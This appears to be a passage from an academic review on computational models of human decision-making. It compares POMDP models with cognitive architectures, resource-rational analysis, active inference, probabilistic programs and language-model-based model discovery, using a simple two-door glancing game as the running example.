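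There is still good reason to start with an optimal agent and add limits one at a time. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, argues that this order exploits an asymmetry between models that assume more rationality and models that assume less. For the forgetful walker in the maze, a model with perfect memory sets the forgetting rate to exactly zero, and enough data can show that this is wrong. A model with some forgetting includes rates very close to zero, and no finite amount of data can rule all of them out. A modeller who starts with perfect memory can therefore learn from the model's failure. This justifies adding a limit when the simpler model fails, but it does not show that the limit is the right one.

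The best reply to the critics is to measure a limit in one task and use it, unchanged, to predict behaviour in another. In the two-door game, a researcher could measure the accuracy of a player's glances, without involving strategy, by having the player take one glance and report what they saw. If the experiment also sets the prize and the price of a glance in money, the only things left to fit are how much the player values money and dislikes effort. A player with an accuracy of 0.8 should then wait for a lead of two, and if they do not, that is evidence against the model. Such predictions have failed in the medical-testing tasks that Busemeyer and Rapoport describe, where people did not keep to a fixed lead.

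### Predicting one task from two others

Chen, Mohr and Galea (2017), in *Predicting explorative motor learning using decision-making and motor noise*, followed this strategy. They asked 24 people to slide a finger across a desk towards a line 15 centimetres away, trying to match an invisible path. Two numbers, direction and curvature, defined each path. After each attempt, people saw a score of up to 50 points that depended on how closely they had matched both. Each person had 25 attempts at each of 24 paths.

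The same people also did two other tasks. In the first, they clicked cells in a 21-by-21 grid to find a hidden one. Each column stood for a direction and each row for a curvature, and the score followed the same formula as in the reaching task, so the search had the same structure without the difficulty of moving accurately. In the second, they traced ten visible paths five times each, and the spread of their errors gave separate measures of motor noise for direction and curvature.

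In the POMDP, the hidden state is the target's cell, the actions are the 441 cells and the observation is the score. The agent starts by assigning equal probability to every cell and updates by Bayes' rule after each score. People did not know the scoring formula, so the agent treats each score as the true one plus a random error with standard deviation $\Gamma$. When $\Gamma$ is 1 point, the agent finds the target in about seven attempts. When $\Gamma$ is larger, it learns more slowly from the same scores.

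Chen, Mohr and Galea fitted $\Gamma$, the model's only free parameter, to each person's average learning curve in the grid task, and the fitted values averaged 8.6 points. The researchers then added each person's measured motor noise to the model and predicted the reaching task without any further fitting. The predictions explained 63% of the variance in people's reaching curves on average, or 76% after excluding four people who had hardly tried any curved paths.

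| Model of the reaching task (20 people) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Each person's own $\Gamma$ and own motor noise | 11.3 |
| Own $\Gamma$, group's average motor noise | 20.4 |
| Group's average $\Gamma$, own motor noise | 26.9 |

Using each person's own values roughly halved the error, so both quantities seem to be fairly stable properties of people. This is much stronger evidence than a good fit, because nobody adjusted either quantity to fit the reaching data. A second experiment supported the role of motor noise. When Chen, Mohr and Galea added the motor noise of six new participants to their scores in the grid task, the participants learned the grid about as slowly as they learned to reach.

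The 63% is a fairer summary than the 76%, because the four excluded people explored badly and the model was meant to explain exploration. The model also learned some strongly curved paths faster and better than people, and it predicted the decline in curvature errors poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.39. One possible reason is that people are less accurate on difficult paths, whereas the model uses the same noise for every path.

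The study gives weaker support to the claim that people explore optimally. Chen, Mohr and Galea approximated the POMDP's solution with QMDP. This method assigns no value to exploration, so they made the agent's choices partly random, with the randomness decreasing from one attempt to the next. They set the initial randomness to maximise points rather than to match human behaviour, as the approach requires. But the agent's exploration comes from this added randomness, and a better solver might explore differently.

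The reward is also questionable because the model maximises the total score over all 25 attempts, while participants earned money only for their best attempt at each target. Someone paid this way can try unpromising paths at no risk, so they should explore more than the model does. In addition, every rival model in the study used the same strategy with different numbers. A simple rule, such as making large changes after low scores and small ones after high scores, might have transferred between the tasks just as well.

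Some proponents describe POMDP models as readily falsifiable, because the modeller can compare the computed behaviour with people's and, if the two differ, try other constraints. Critics object to this revising of constraints after a mismatch. The defence is convincing only when the new constraints face a test like the reaching task, where the modeller cannot adjust them.

### When a simple rule earns almost as much

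Even a model with no free parameters may not distinguish an optimal person from one who follows a rule of thumb. In the two-door game, with a prize of 10 points and a price of 0.5 per glance, several strategies earn nearly the same:

| Strategy | Average points | Share of the best score | Share of the possible gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess without looking | 5 | 63% | 0% |
| Look once | 7.5 | 94% | 85% |
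| Busemeyer and Rapoport's shortsighted rule | 7.80 | 98% | 95% |
| Wait for a lead of two | 7.94 | 100% | 100% |
| Wait for a lead of three | 7.42 | 93% | 82% |

Someone who earns 94% of the best score may be following a rule that ignores the odds, the points lost by looking, and the future, a problem psychologists call flat payoffs. The percentage also overstates the player's skill, since a blind guess earns 63%. Measured from that baseline, looking once captures 85% of the possible gain. The shortsighted player wrongly counts the points already lost to earlier looks, but this lowers their score by only 0.14 points a game.

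Near-optimal scores are therefore poor evidence of optimal reasoning. Bowers and Davis argue that, for Bayesian models in general, a theory that people are optimal will usually make similar predictions to a theory that they are merely good at the task, and that researchers rarely compare the two. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* suggests a useful kind of baseline for such comparisons, one that only avoids the extremes. For the doors, this would be a player who neither guesses blindly nor looks for ever.

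The modeller can distinguish the theories better by comparing behaviour instead of scores. A player who looks once and a player who waits for a lead of two behave differently in every game, because only the second looks again. Even the shortsighted player behaves differently from the optimal one in 32% of games. The modeller should therefore look for situations in which the theories predict different actions, however little the difference is worth to the player.

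Raising the prize helps only partly. With a prize of 100 points, the best strategy is to wait for a lead of four. Looking once earns only 83% as much, but waiting for a lead of three earns 99.7% as much. There is nearly always a strategy close to the best one that earns almost as much, so an experiment can more easily show that people avoid mistakes that lose many points than that they have found the optimum.

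Averaging over people can hide mistakes too. In tasks where people judge which of two equally likely stimuli they saw, the group average is usually close to unbiased. Rahnev and Denison reanalysed data from 17 people who each judged which way a pattern was tilted in four sessions. In 57 of the 68 sessions, the person significantly favoured one answer. Biases in opposite directions can cancel out, so the average can be unbiased even when every individual is biased.

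### People who are still learning

Flat payoffs also make the best strategy hard to learn. Looking once and waiting for a lead of two differ by an average of 0.44 points a game, but scores vary so much by luck that a player learning by trial and error would need about 460 games with each strategy before the difference reached twice its standard error. Telling the shortsighted rule from the best one would take about 3,200 games with each. People can also reason about the game, so they may find the best strategy sooner, but a participant who plays 50 games is unlikely to have found it by experience alone.

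A solved policy describes someone who has finished adapting. If the modeller fits it to someone who is still adapting, the difference distorts the estimates. A beginner who looks only once would seem to dislike glancing, when they may not have discovered that waiting for a lead of two works better. The estimated dislike would then fall with practice, although the player's preferences had not changed.

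Researchers often deal with this by training people first. Snider and colleagues had participants complete all the conditions of the disc task in two sessions on different days, then confirmed that scores no longer changed during the test. Training makes the comparison with an optimal planner fairer, but it limits the conclusion to practised people. Many applications involve unpractised people, such as someone opening a new program. Chandramouli and colleagues recognise that continual learning and exploration make everyday behaviour harder to model.

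A POMDP can already represent some learning. In the reaching study, the agent learns where the target is by following a fixed policy and updating its belief. It does not learn how the scoring works, because $\Gamma$ stays the same throughout. People searched for 24 targets in each task, so they could have learned to interpret the scores more precisely. Estimating $\Gamma$ separately for the early and late targets would show whether it reflects a lasting limit or partly inexperience.

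A modeller can include this second kind of learning by making the unknown rules of the task part of the hidden state, so that the optimal agent learns them as it goes. Huang and Rao did this when they modelled the monkeys as uncertain about the strength of the motion. The drawback is that the agent's early behaviour depends heavily on its initial expectations, so the modeller has to specify another prior, and the freedom to choose priors is what the critics distrust most.

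Other adaptation takes years. Children under about ten do not combine information from several senses optimally, according to studies that Rahnev and Denison review. In one study, children judged better than adults when two visual cues conflicted, because adults merged the cues automatically and could no longer use them separately. Automatic merging is probably useful in everyday life, where such cues usually agree. Whether it counts as optimal depends on whether the modeller treats it as a limit or as part of the strategy.

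Haas and Klein (2020) argue that a complete explanation must cover three time scales (the current episode, a person's development and the evolution of the species) because mental processes compete for shared resources on all of them. Hours spent learning to type, for example, are not available for learning to read music. A model of a single task leaves out this competition, so a skill that looks underdeveloped within the task may result from a sensible division of effort across a lifetime. But a modeller who accepts this explanation needs independent evidence about the other demands on the person's time, because otherwise the same explanation could be given for any failure.

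## Other ways of building models of agents

With a POMDP, the modeller describes the task and the person's limits, and a computer works out the behaviour. In other approaches, the modeller writes the strategy themselves, fits a curve to what people did, or trains a network on recordings of human choices.

The two-door game can be used to compare these approaches. In one version, a correct choice earns 10 points, each glance is right 80% of the time and deducts 0.5 points, and a player has learned to keep glancing until one door leads by two. The experimenter then raises the deduction to 1 point per glance. The POMDP predicts that a fully adapted player will glance once and open the door they saw. To get this prediction, the modeller only has to change one number and solve the problem again. Some of the other approaches can also predict this before anyone has played with the new deduction,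 but several cannot.

### Rules written by hand

Cognitive architectures simulate the parts of the mind that stay the same across tasks. One of the best known is ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson and colleagues developed. It has separate modules for vision, hand movements, memory and current goals. For each task, a modeller writes production rules, which are instructions of the form "if the modules contain this, do that". One rule fires at a time, and each firing normally takes 50 milliseconds.

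Three rules are enough to model the player in the two-door game: glance if neither door is ahead by two, open the left door if it is ahead by two, and open the right door if it is ahead by two. These rules reproduce the player's behaviour at the old price and predict how long a game takes. But they don't depend on the price, so the simulated player still waits for a lead of two after the price has doubled. Chandramouli and colleagues object that modellers have to update such rules by hand for every new situation or person. They call this hand-coding "sophisticated guessing", a phrase from the psychologist Richard Shiffrin.

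This objection is weaker when the architecture can learn. ACT-R can give each rule a utility, which rises when a reward follows the rule and is lower when the reward takes longer to arrive. If the modeller writes competing rules for leads of one, two and three, practice at the new price should move the simulated player towards looking once. The player still cannot adopt a strategy that the modeller did not write. For instance, the best lead shrinks as a deadline approaches, and the player could learn this only if some rules referred to the time left.

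Architectures help answer the complaint that modellers can invent any limit they like. Each module is meant to work the same way in every task, so modellers have less freedom to assume a new kind of memory for each experiment.

### Choosing from a list of strategies

Lieder and Griffiths turned resource rationality into a procedure, which Chandramouli and colleagues summarise in five steps:

1. Describe what a mental ability is for.
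2. Set out the algorithms the mind could use, with their costs and the value of their results.
3. Find the algorithm with the best balance of value and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with data.
5. Revise and repeat until the result is satisfactory.

If the modeller's list for the two doors contains every rule of the form "wait for a lead of $k$", the third step gives a lead of two at the old penalty per glance and one at the new penalty, just as the POMDP does. But if the list contains only rules that fix the number of glances in advance and then go with the majority, the best rule is to look once at either penalty. At the old penalty, one glance earns 7.5 points on average, three earn 7.46 and five earn 6.92. The analysis would then be wrong about the player's original strategy and would predict no change.

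A POMDP solver searches over every policy that uses the agent's belief, including stopping rules the modeller has not thought of. The advantage of listing algorithms is that the modeller can attach a cost to running each one. Ordinary POMDP models leave this cost out, although metalevel MDPs include it. Chandramouli and colleagues also find that the five steps suit the study of a single mental ability better than complex everyday behaviour, because the steps give little guidance on defining the decision problem or finding its policy.

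### Curves and learning rules

General methods of data analysis do not assume that people behave optimally. In *Bayesian workflow*, Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020) distinguish Bayesian inference, which computes how plausible each parameter value is given the data, from the larger job of building, checking, improving and comparing models. They expect a modeller to fit a series of models, some of which will turn out to be poor choices. In one example, about golf putts, they replace a logistic regression with a model built from first principles, test that model on new data, and then extend it to include how hard the player hits the ball.

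For the two doors, the equivalent of the first golf model is a curve for the probability that the player opens a door at a lead of $\ell$:

$$\Pr(\text{open} \mid \ell) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\ell)}}.$$

This curve, fitted to games at the old price, rises steeply between leads of one and two. It has no term for price, so it predicts no change in behaviour when the price changes. To add the price, the modeller needs games at two or more prices and has to guess how the price shifts the curve. In the POMDP, the rules of the game determine that shift.

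The curve is better at revealing unexpected behaviour. If the modeller adds the number of glances so far as a predictor, the fit can show that people decide on weaker evidence late in a sequence, as they did in the medical tasks that Busemeyer and Rapoport reviewed. The optimal policy for the doors never depends on that number, so someone who fitted only the POMDP would have to find the pattern in the POMDP's errors.

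*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* covers four uses of models: simulating behaviour, estimating parameters, comparing theories and inferring hidden quantities, such as the value a person places on an option. Its advice starts with the design of the experiment. Wilson and Collins, who wrote it, recommend looking first for the effect of interest in simple statistics, because in their experience modelling rarely helps when those show nothing. Their example models are learning rules written by hand. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a person who receives reward $r$ updates the value $V$ of the chosen option by

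$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

Suppose the player applies this rule to whole strategies, with a learning rate of 0.1. After long practice at the old price, they value waiting for a lead of two at 7.94 points and looking once at 7.5. At the new price, these strategies earn 6.47 and 7 points on average. If we ignore luck, the value of waiting for a lead of two falls below 7 after ten more games with that strategy. The learning rule therefore predicts a gradual change that starts only once the player has experienced the new price. The POMDP predicts which strategy the player will settle on, but not how the change happens. A player who switched in the first game, after reading the new price in the instructions, would be evidence against the learning rule.

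### Programs that run forwards and backwards

In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) distinguish forward models, which predict behaviour from a person's beliefs and goals, from inverse models, which infer beliefs and goals from behaviour. Probabilistic programming languages let a modeller get both from the same code. Programs in these languages can make random choices, and the computer can infer from a program's output which choices probably produced it.

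Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues apply this idea to agents in an online textbook, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*. The agent is a function that takes a belief and computes the expected utility of each action by calling itself on the situations that might follow. It then picks an action at random, with higher probability for actions with higher expected utility. The modeller specifies the task and the possible goals, and the strategy follows from them.

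In the two-door game, suppose an observer does not know how large a penalty, in points, the player attaches to a glance, and considers 0.5 and 1 equally likely. The player, with one door ahead by one, glances again. Under the noise model from earlier sections with $\beta = 3$, a player does this 79% of the time if the penalty is 0.5 and 25% of the time if it is 1. The observer should now give the lower penalty a probability of 76%, or 91% after seeing the same choice in a second game. If the experimenter then deducts an extra half point per glance, the observer can run the program forwards with the new total penalty and predict that the player will mostly look once.

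Inverse rational control makes the same kind of inference with trained networks. Writing the agent as a program is attractive because biases are easy to add. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues consider someone choosing a place to eat who heads towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. An observer who assumes consistent planning would conclude that the person prefers doughnuts. If the program can also overweight immediate rewards, the person may prefer the café but have given in to temptation. A single walk is consistent with both explanations, so the observer needs more walks or a prior to choose between them.

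The calculation becomes slow in larger problems. Ten glances can produce 1,024 sequences of results, and evaluating each one recursively soon becomes impractical unless the modeller merges equivalent histories or uses an approximate solver.

### Preferred observations instead of rewards

Active inference comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds, roughly, that organisms act to improve the fit between their surroundings and their internal model of those surroundings. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) notes that active inference models of decisions under uncertainty are typically POMDPs. The modeller specifies the usual states, actions, transitions and observations but replaces the reward with a distribution $\tilde P(o)$, which gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers.

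Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives the most common form of the quantity that the agent minimises, its expected free energy:

$$G(a) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid a)}\big[\ln \tilde P(o)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid a)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(s\mid o,a)\,\|\,Q(s\mid a)\big)\Big].$$

Here $a$ is a sequence of actions and $Q$ stands for the agent's predictions. The part of the expression with $\tilde P$ favours actions that lead to preferred observations. The other part favours informative actions, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far an observation would move the agent's belief about the state.

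A modeller can turn a reward into a preference by making $\tilde P(o)$ proportional to $e^{\lambda R(o)}$. Minimising $G$ then maximises the expected reward plus $1/\lambda$ times the expected information. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, one nat, the unit of information in this formula, counts as much as 5 points of reward.

In the standard form, the agent compares fixed sequences of actions and ignores that it could react to what it sees. The plan "glance, then open the left door" finds the prize half the time, as often as opening the left door at once. In this calculation the glance does not help find the prize, so only the information it provides can justify it. A first glance provides 0.19 nats on average, and the agent glances only if $0.19/\lambda$ exceeds the penalty for glancing. The prize does not affect this comparison, so with the same $\lambda$, an agent playing for 1,000 points would look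 no longer than one playing for 10.

If the agent replans after each glance, it waits for a lead of two at the original penalty per glance whenever $\lambda$ is between 0.09 and 0.25. When the penalty doubles, an agent with a $\lambda$ of 0.1 still waits for a lead of two, one with 0.15 looks once, and one with 0.2 guesses without looking. The behaviour at the original penalty is therefore compatible with three different predictions for the doubled penalty.

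*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) proves when active inference gives the same actions as a POMDP. The proof assumes that the agent knows how the world works and computes its beliefs exactly, and that $\lambda$ grows without limit. Under these conditions, the standard scheme can match the POMDP's best policy only when planning one step ahead. In the two-door game, it would never glance and would earn 5 points instead of 7.94. A newer scheme, sophisticated inference, anticipates how the agent's beliefs will change and matches the best policy over any finite number of steps.

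With a smaller $\lambda$, even sophisticated inference can differ from the POMDP, depending on whether the player sees what is behind the door. This detail is irrelevant to an agent interested only in points. If the player sees the result, opening the door removes all remaining uncertainty about the prize. Every strategy that ends with opening a door then brings the same total information, 0.69 nats, so the information cannot affect the choice of strategy. If the experimenter hides the result and pays the player at the end of the session, only the glances bring information, and an agent with a $\lambda$ between 0.28 and 0.52 waits for a lead of two at both prices.

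An experimenter could compare the two conditions with human players. If people looked longer when the result was hidden, that would be evidence that they value information for its own sake. It would count against a reward made up only of points, but it would not refute POMDP models in general, because a modeller could add curiosity to the reward.

Wei shows that, under some assumptions, the information term partly compensates for the standard scheme's failure to anticipate its own future observations, but warns that the term can also distract the agent from the task. The formula varies between publications. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) includes a novelty term, which would reward a player for learning how accurate their own glances are. Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026), in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, note that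 the published versions are not equivalent in general. They also show that, once the agent's model of the world is fixed, minimising expected free energy is a type of decision problem that a series of RL updates can solve. Active inference therefore does not necessarily need its own solvers.

### Networks trained on human choices

The simplest way to predict people's behaviour is to train a network to copy it. Such an imitation network learns to predict the action that people chose in each situation. If it were trained on games at the old price, it would learn to open a door at a lead of two. A million more games at that price would not help it predict what happens at the new price, because the price would never vary in its training data. It needs recordings from many versions of the game.

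Ho and Griffiths describe how the balance between psychological theory and generic machine learning shifts as the number of different problems grows. In the 2015 Choice Prediction Competition, entrants used people's choice frequencies for 90 pairs of gambles to predict how often people would choose each gamble in other pairs. Psychological models mostly beat off-the-shelf machine learning, and the winner combined several known rules of thumb. In a later competition with 210 training pairs, fairly generic machine learning did better than psychological theories. With more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing theory, but a model that mixed classic theories matched the network and needed much less data to do so.

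Centaur is a language model trained on a large collection of psychology experiments. It works from a written description of the task, so a researcher can change the price in the description and get a prediction without recording new games. Its developers call it a foundation model of human cognition. Critics reply that predicting choices does not explain them, because a system can give the right answer for reasons unrelated to the person's.

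Suppose Centaur predicted that players would look less when the price of looking was higher. It might have weighed the price against the prize, or it might only have learned that people look less when the price is higher. A researcher could test this by doubling the prize along with the price. The best strategy would then stay at a lead of two, but a model that had learned only the simpler pattern would still predict less looking. Human players would also have to play this version, since they may not follow the best strategy.

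Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, accept that highly predictive models offer limited insight into mechanisms, so they use Centaur to improve a simpler model. Participants chose between two fictitious products in 96 trials. Four experts, with validities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, had approved or disapproved of each product. The method starts with a simple strategy, such as following the most valid expert who rated the two products differently. It finds the choices that Centaur predicts better than this strategy does and gives them to another language model, which rewrites the strategy's code.

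After five rounds, the rewritten models had an average AIC of 80.72, compared with 72.5 for Centaur, where lower is better. The best model reached 71.73 by giving extra weight to the best expert, a compromise between following that expert alone and weighing all four. Its small advantage over Centaur is not strong evidence that it is better, because it was the best of 30 runs and the same participants' choices were used to revise and score the models. The more useful result is that a few lines of readable code predicted these choices about as well as a very large network.

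### Language models as model builders

Other researchers let a language model propose the theory from the start. A program fits each proposal to human data, and the language model then tries to improve on the best one so far. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it helps to include what people say while they decide. Seventy-two participants thought aloud as they made 19 choices, each between two gambles. For each person, the language model received their choices either alone or with a transcript of their thoughts. The researchers ran the search ten times per condition and kept the model that did best on ten choices the language model had not seen.

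The transcripts improved the fit for 59.7% of participants and moved 69.4% to a different class of model. Many moved from the "explicit comparator" class, which calculates the difference in value between the gambles, to the "integrated utility" class, which first works out a separate value for each gamble.

This is weaker evidence than it appears. Xie and colleagues do not report how often two searches using choices alone would put the same person in different classes. Two random assignments to three equally common classes would differ 67% of the time. The best model also did not improve for 29 participants, at least seven of whom were among the 50 who changed class. The two largest classes may not be very different either, because with two gambles, a common rule that turns separate values into choice probabilities gives exactly the same predictions as a rule based on the difference between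 those values. The improvement in fit is better supported, although the held-out choices also guided the search.

Records of thought could still help when a choice has more than one possible explanation. For example, they could show whether a player who looks only once has poor eyesight or dislikes glancing.

An automatic search can also find models that fit well by cheating. A program could predict perfectly whether a player will glance again by checking whether the recording contains another glance. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, guard against this with a validator, which changes the later part of a recording and rejects any model whose earlier predictions change as a result. Another component removes redundant parameters. They tested the method on existing data from three tasks, and scored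 the models on participants who had played no part in the search. Lower BIC scores are better:

| Task | Participants | Best standard model | Search from a blank template | Search from a standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 548 | 255.2 | 240.5 | 221.2 |
| Learning | 386 | 76.1 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| Memory | 1,358 | 61.8 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

The discovered models outperformed the standard models on all three tasks, but the standard planning models were simplified versions of published ones. Starting the search from an established theory helped on the planning task, but on the other two the search did better from a blank template.

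A program found in this way usually gives the probability of each choice after a given history. If every game in the data had the same price, nothing in the data would lead the search to include the price, and the program would predict no change in choices when the price changed. A language model can instead write a program for the task itself. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) give a language model a short description of an environment, the format of its states, and ten recordings of actions, observations and rewards. The language model writes the transition function, the observation function, the reward and the starting distribution as code. It never sees the hidden states, so the method scores each draft by how well the beliefs the draft produces explain the observations, and the language model then revises the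 code.

The method was competitive with a version of the RL algorithm DreamerV3 that had trained on 330 times as many episodes. Its performance fell when the researchers withheld meaningful information about the environment, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from what the language model already knows. In the two-door example, ten games would contain about 29 glances, enough to estimate the accuracy of a glance with a standard error of about 0.07. A planner could then compute the new strategy as soon as someone changed the price in the code. However, the resulting agent has no human limits unless someone adds them.

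### Combining them with a POMDP

| Approach | What the modeller writes | What the computer finds | Human data needed | Prediction when a glance becomes dearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMDP | Task, limits and reward | Best policy | Enough to estimate the limits | Look once |
| Production rules | Strategy | Timing, and the best of the written rules if it can learn | Enough to choose the rules | No change until someone adds rules or the model practises |
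| Resource-rational analysis | Algorithms and their costs | Best algorithm on the list | Enough to estimate the costs | Look once, if the list includes the lead rules |
| Fitted curve | Shape of the curve | Its parameters | Games at several prices | No change without such games |
| Probabilistic program | Task, possible goals and biases | Behaviour, or the goals behind it | A few informative choices | Mostly look once |
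| Active inference | Task, limits and preferred observations | Plan with the lowest expected free energy | Enough to estimate $\lambda$ | Depends on $\lambda$ and the version |
| Imitation network | Network and its inputs | Strategy that people used | Many choices in varied games | No change without varied games |
| Code from a language model | Instructions and scoring rule | Program that fits best | Choices, perhaps with transcripts | Depends on whether the code includes the price |

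Several of these approaches can be combined with a POMDP. Cognitive architectures fit most naturally, because their modules can serve as the internal environment and RL can replace their handwritten rules. Chandramouli and colleagues describe their approach in much this way. A probabilistic program can contain a POMDP, and active inference already uses one with a different objective.

The Bayesian workflow can guide how modellers fit and check any model, including a POMDP. *Bayesian Workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2026) covers one of its tools, simulation-based calibration, which extends parameter recovery. The modeller repeatedly draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them and fits the model to those data. If the fitting method estimates uncertainty correctly, the true value should fall in the lowest tenth of the estimated distribution in 10% of the simulations.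 This would be a useful check on the approximate methods that POMDP modellers rely on, which can produce narrow distributions around wrong values.

Models learned from data can show where a POMDP falls short. If Centaur or an imitation network predicts some choices much better than the POMDP does, those choices follow a pattern the theory lacks. The modeller still has to propose a limit that explains the pattern and test that limit in another task.

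Equations from psychology can also guide language models that simulate people. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) instructed language models to revise their beliefs about a defendant's guilt according to formulas for biased reasoning. Large models could follow the formulas approximately but small ones could not, though RL training reduced the small models' error by 26.5% on parameter values outside the training range. One of the formulas raises the strength of each piece of evidence to a power. With a power of 0.5, two "left" glances in the two-door game would give a belief of 0.8 instead of the 0.941 given by Bayes' rule. A POMDP modeller could replace Bayes' rule with this formula and compute the best strategy for a player who reasons that way.

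Recordings of human behaviour can also speed up the solver by giving the policy a sensible starting point for RL. The modeller then has to check that a policy that starts with random actions learns the same behaviour. Otherwise, the model may seem to predict behaviour that it partly copied from the recordings.
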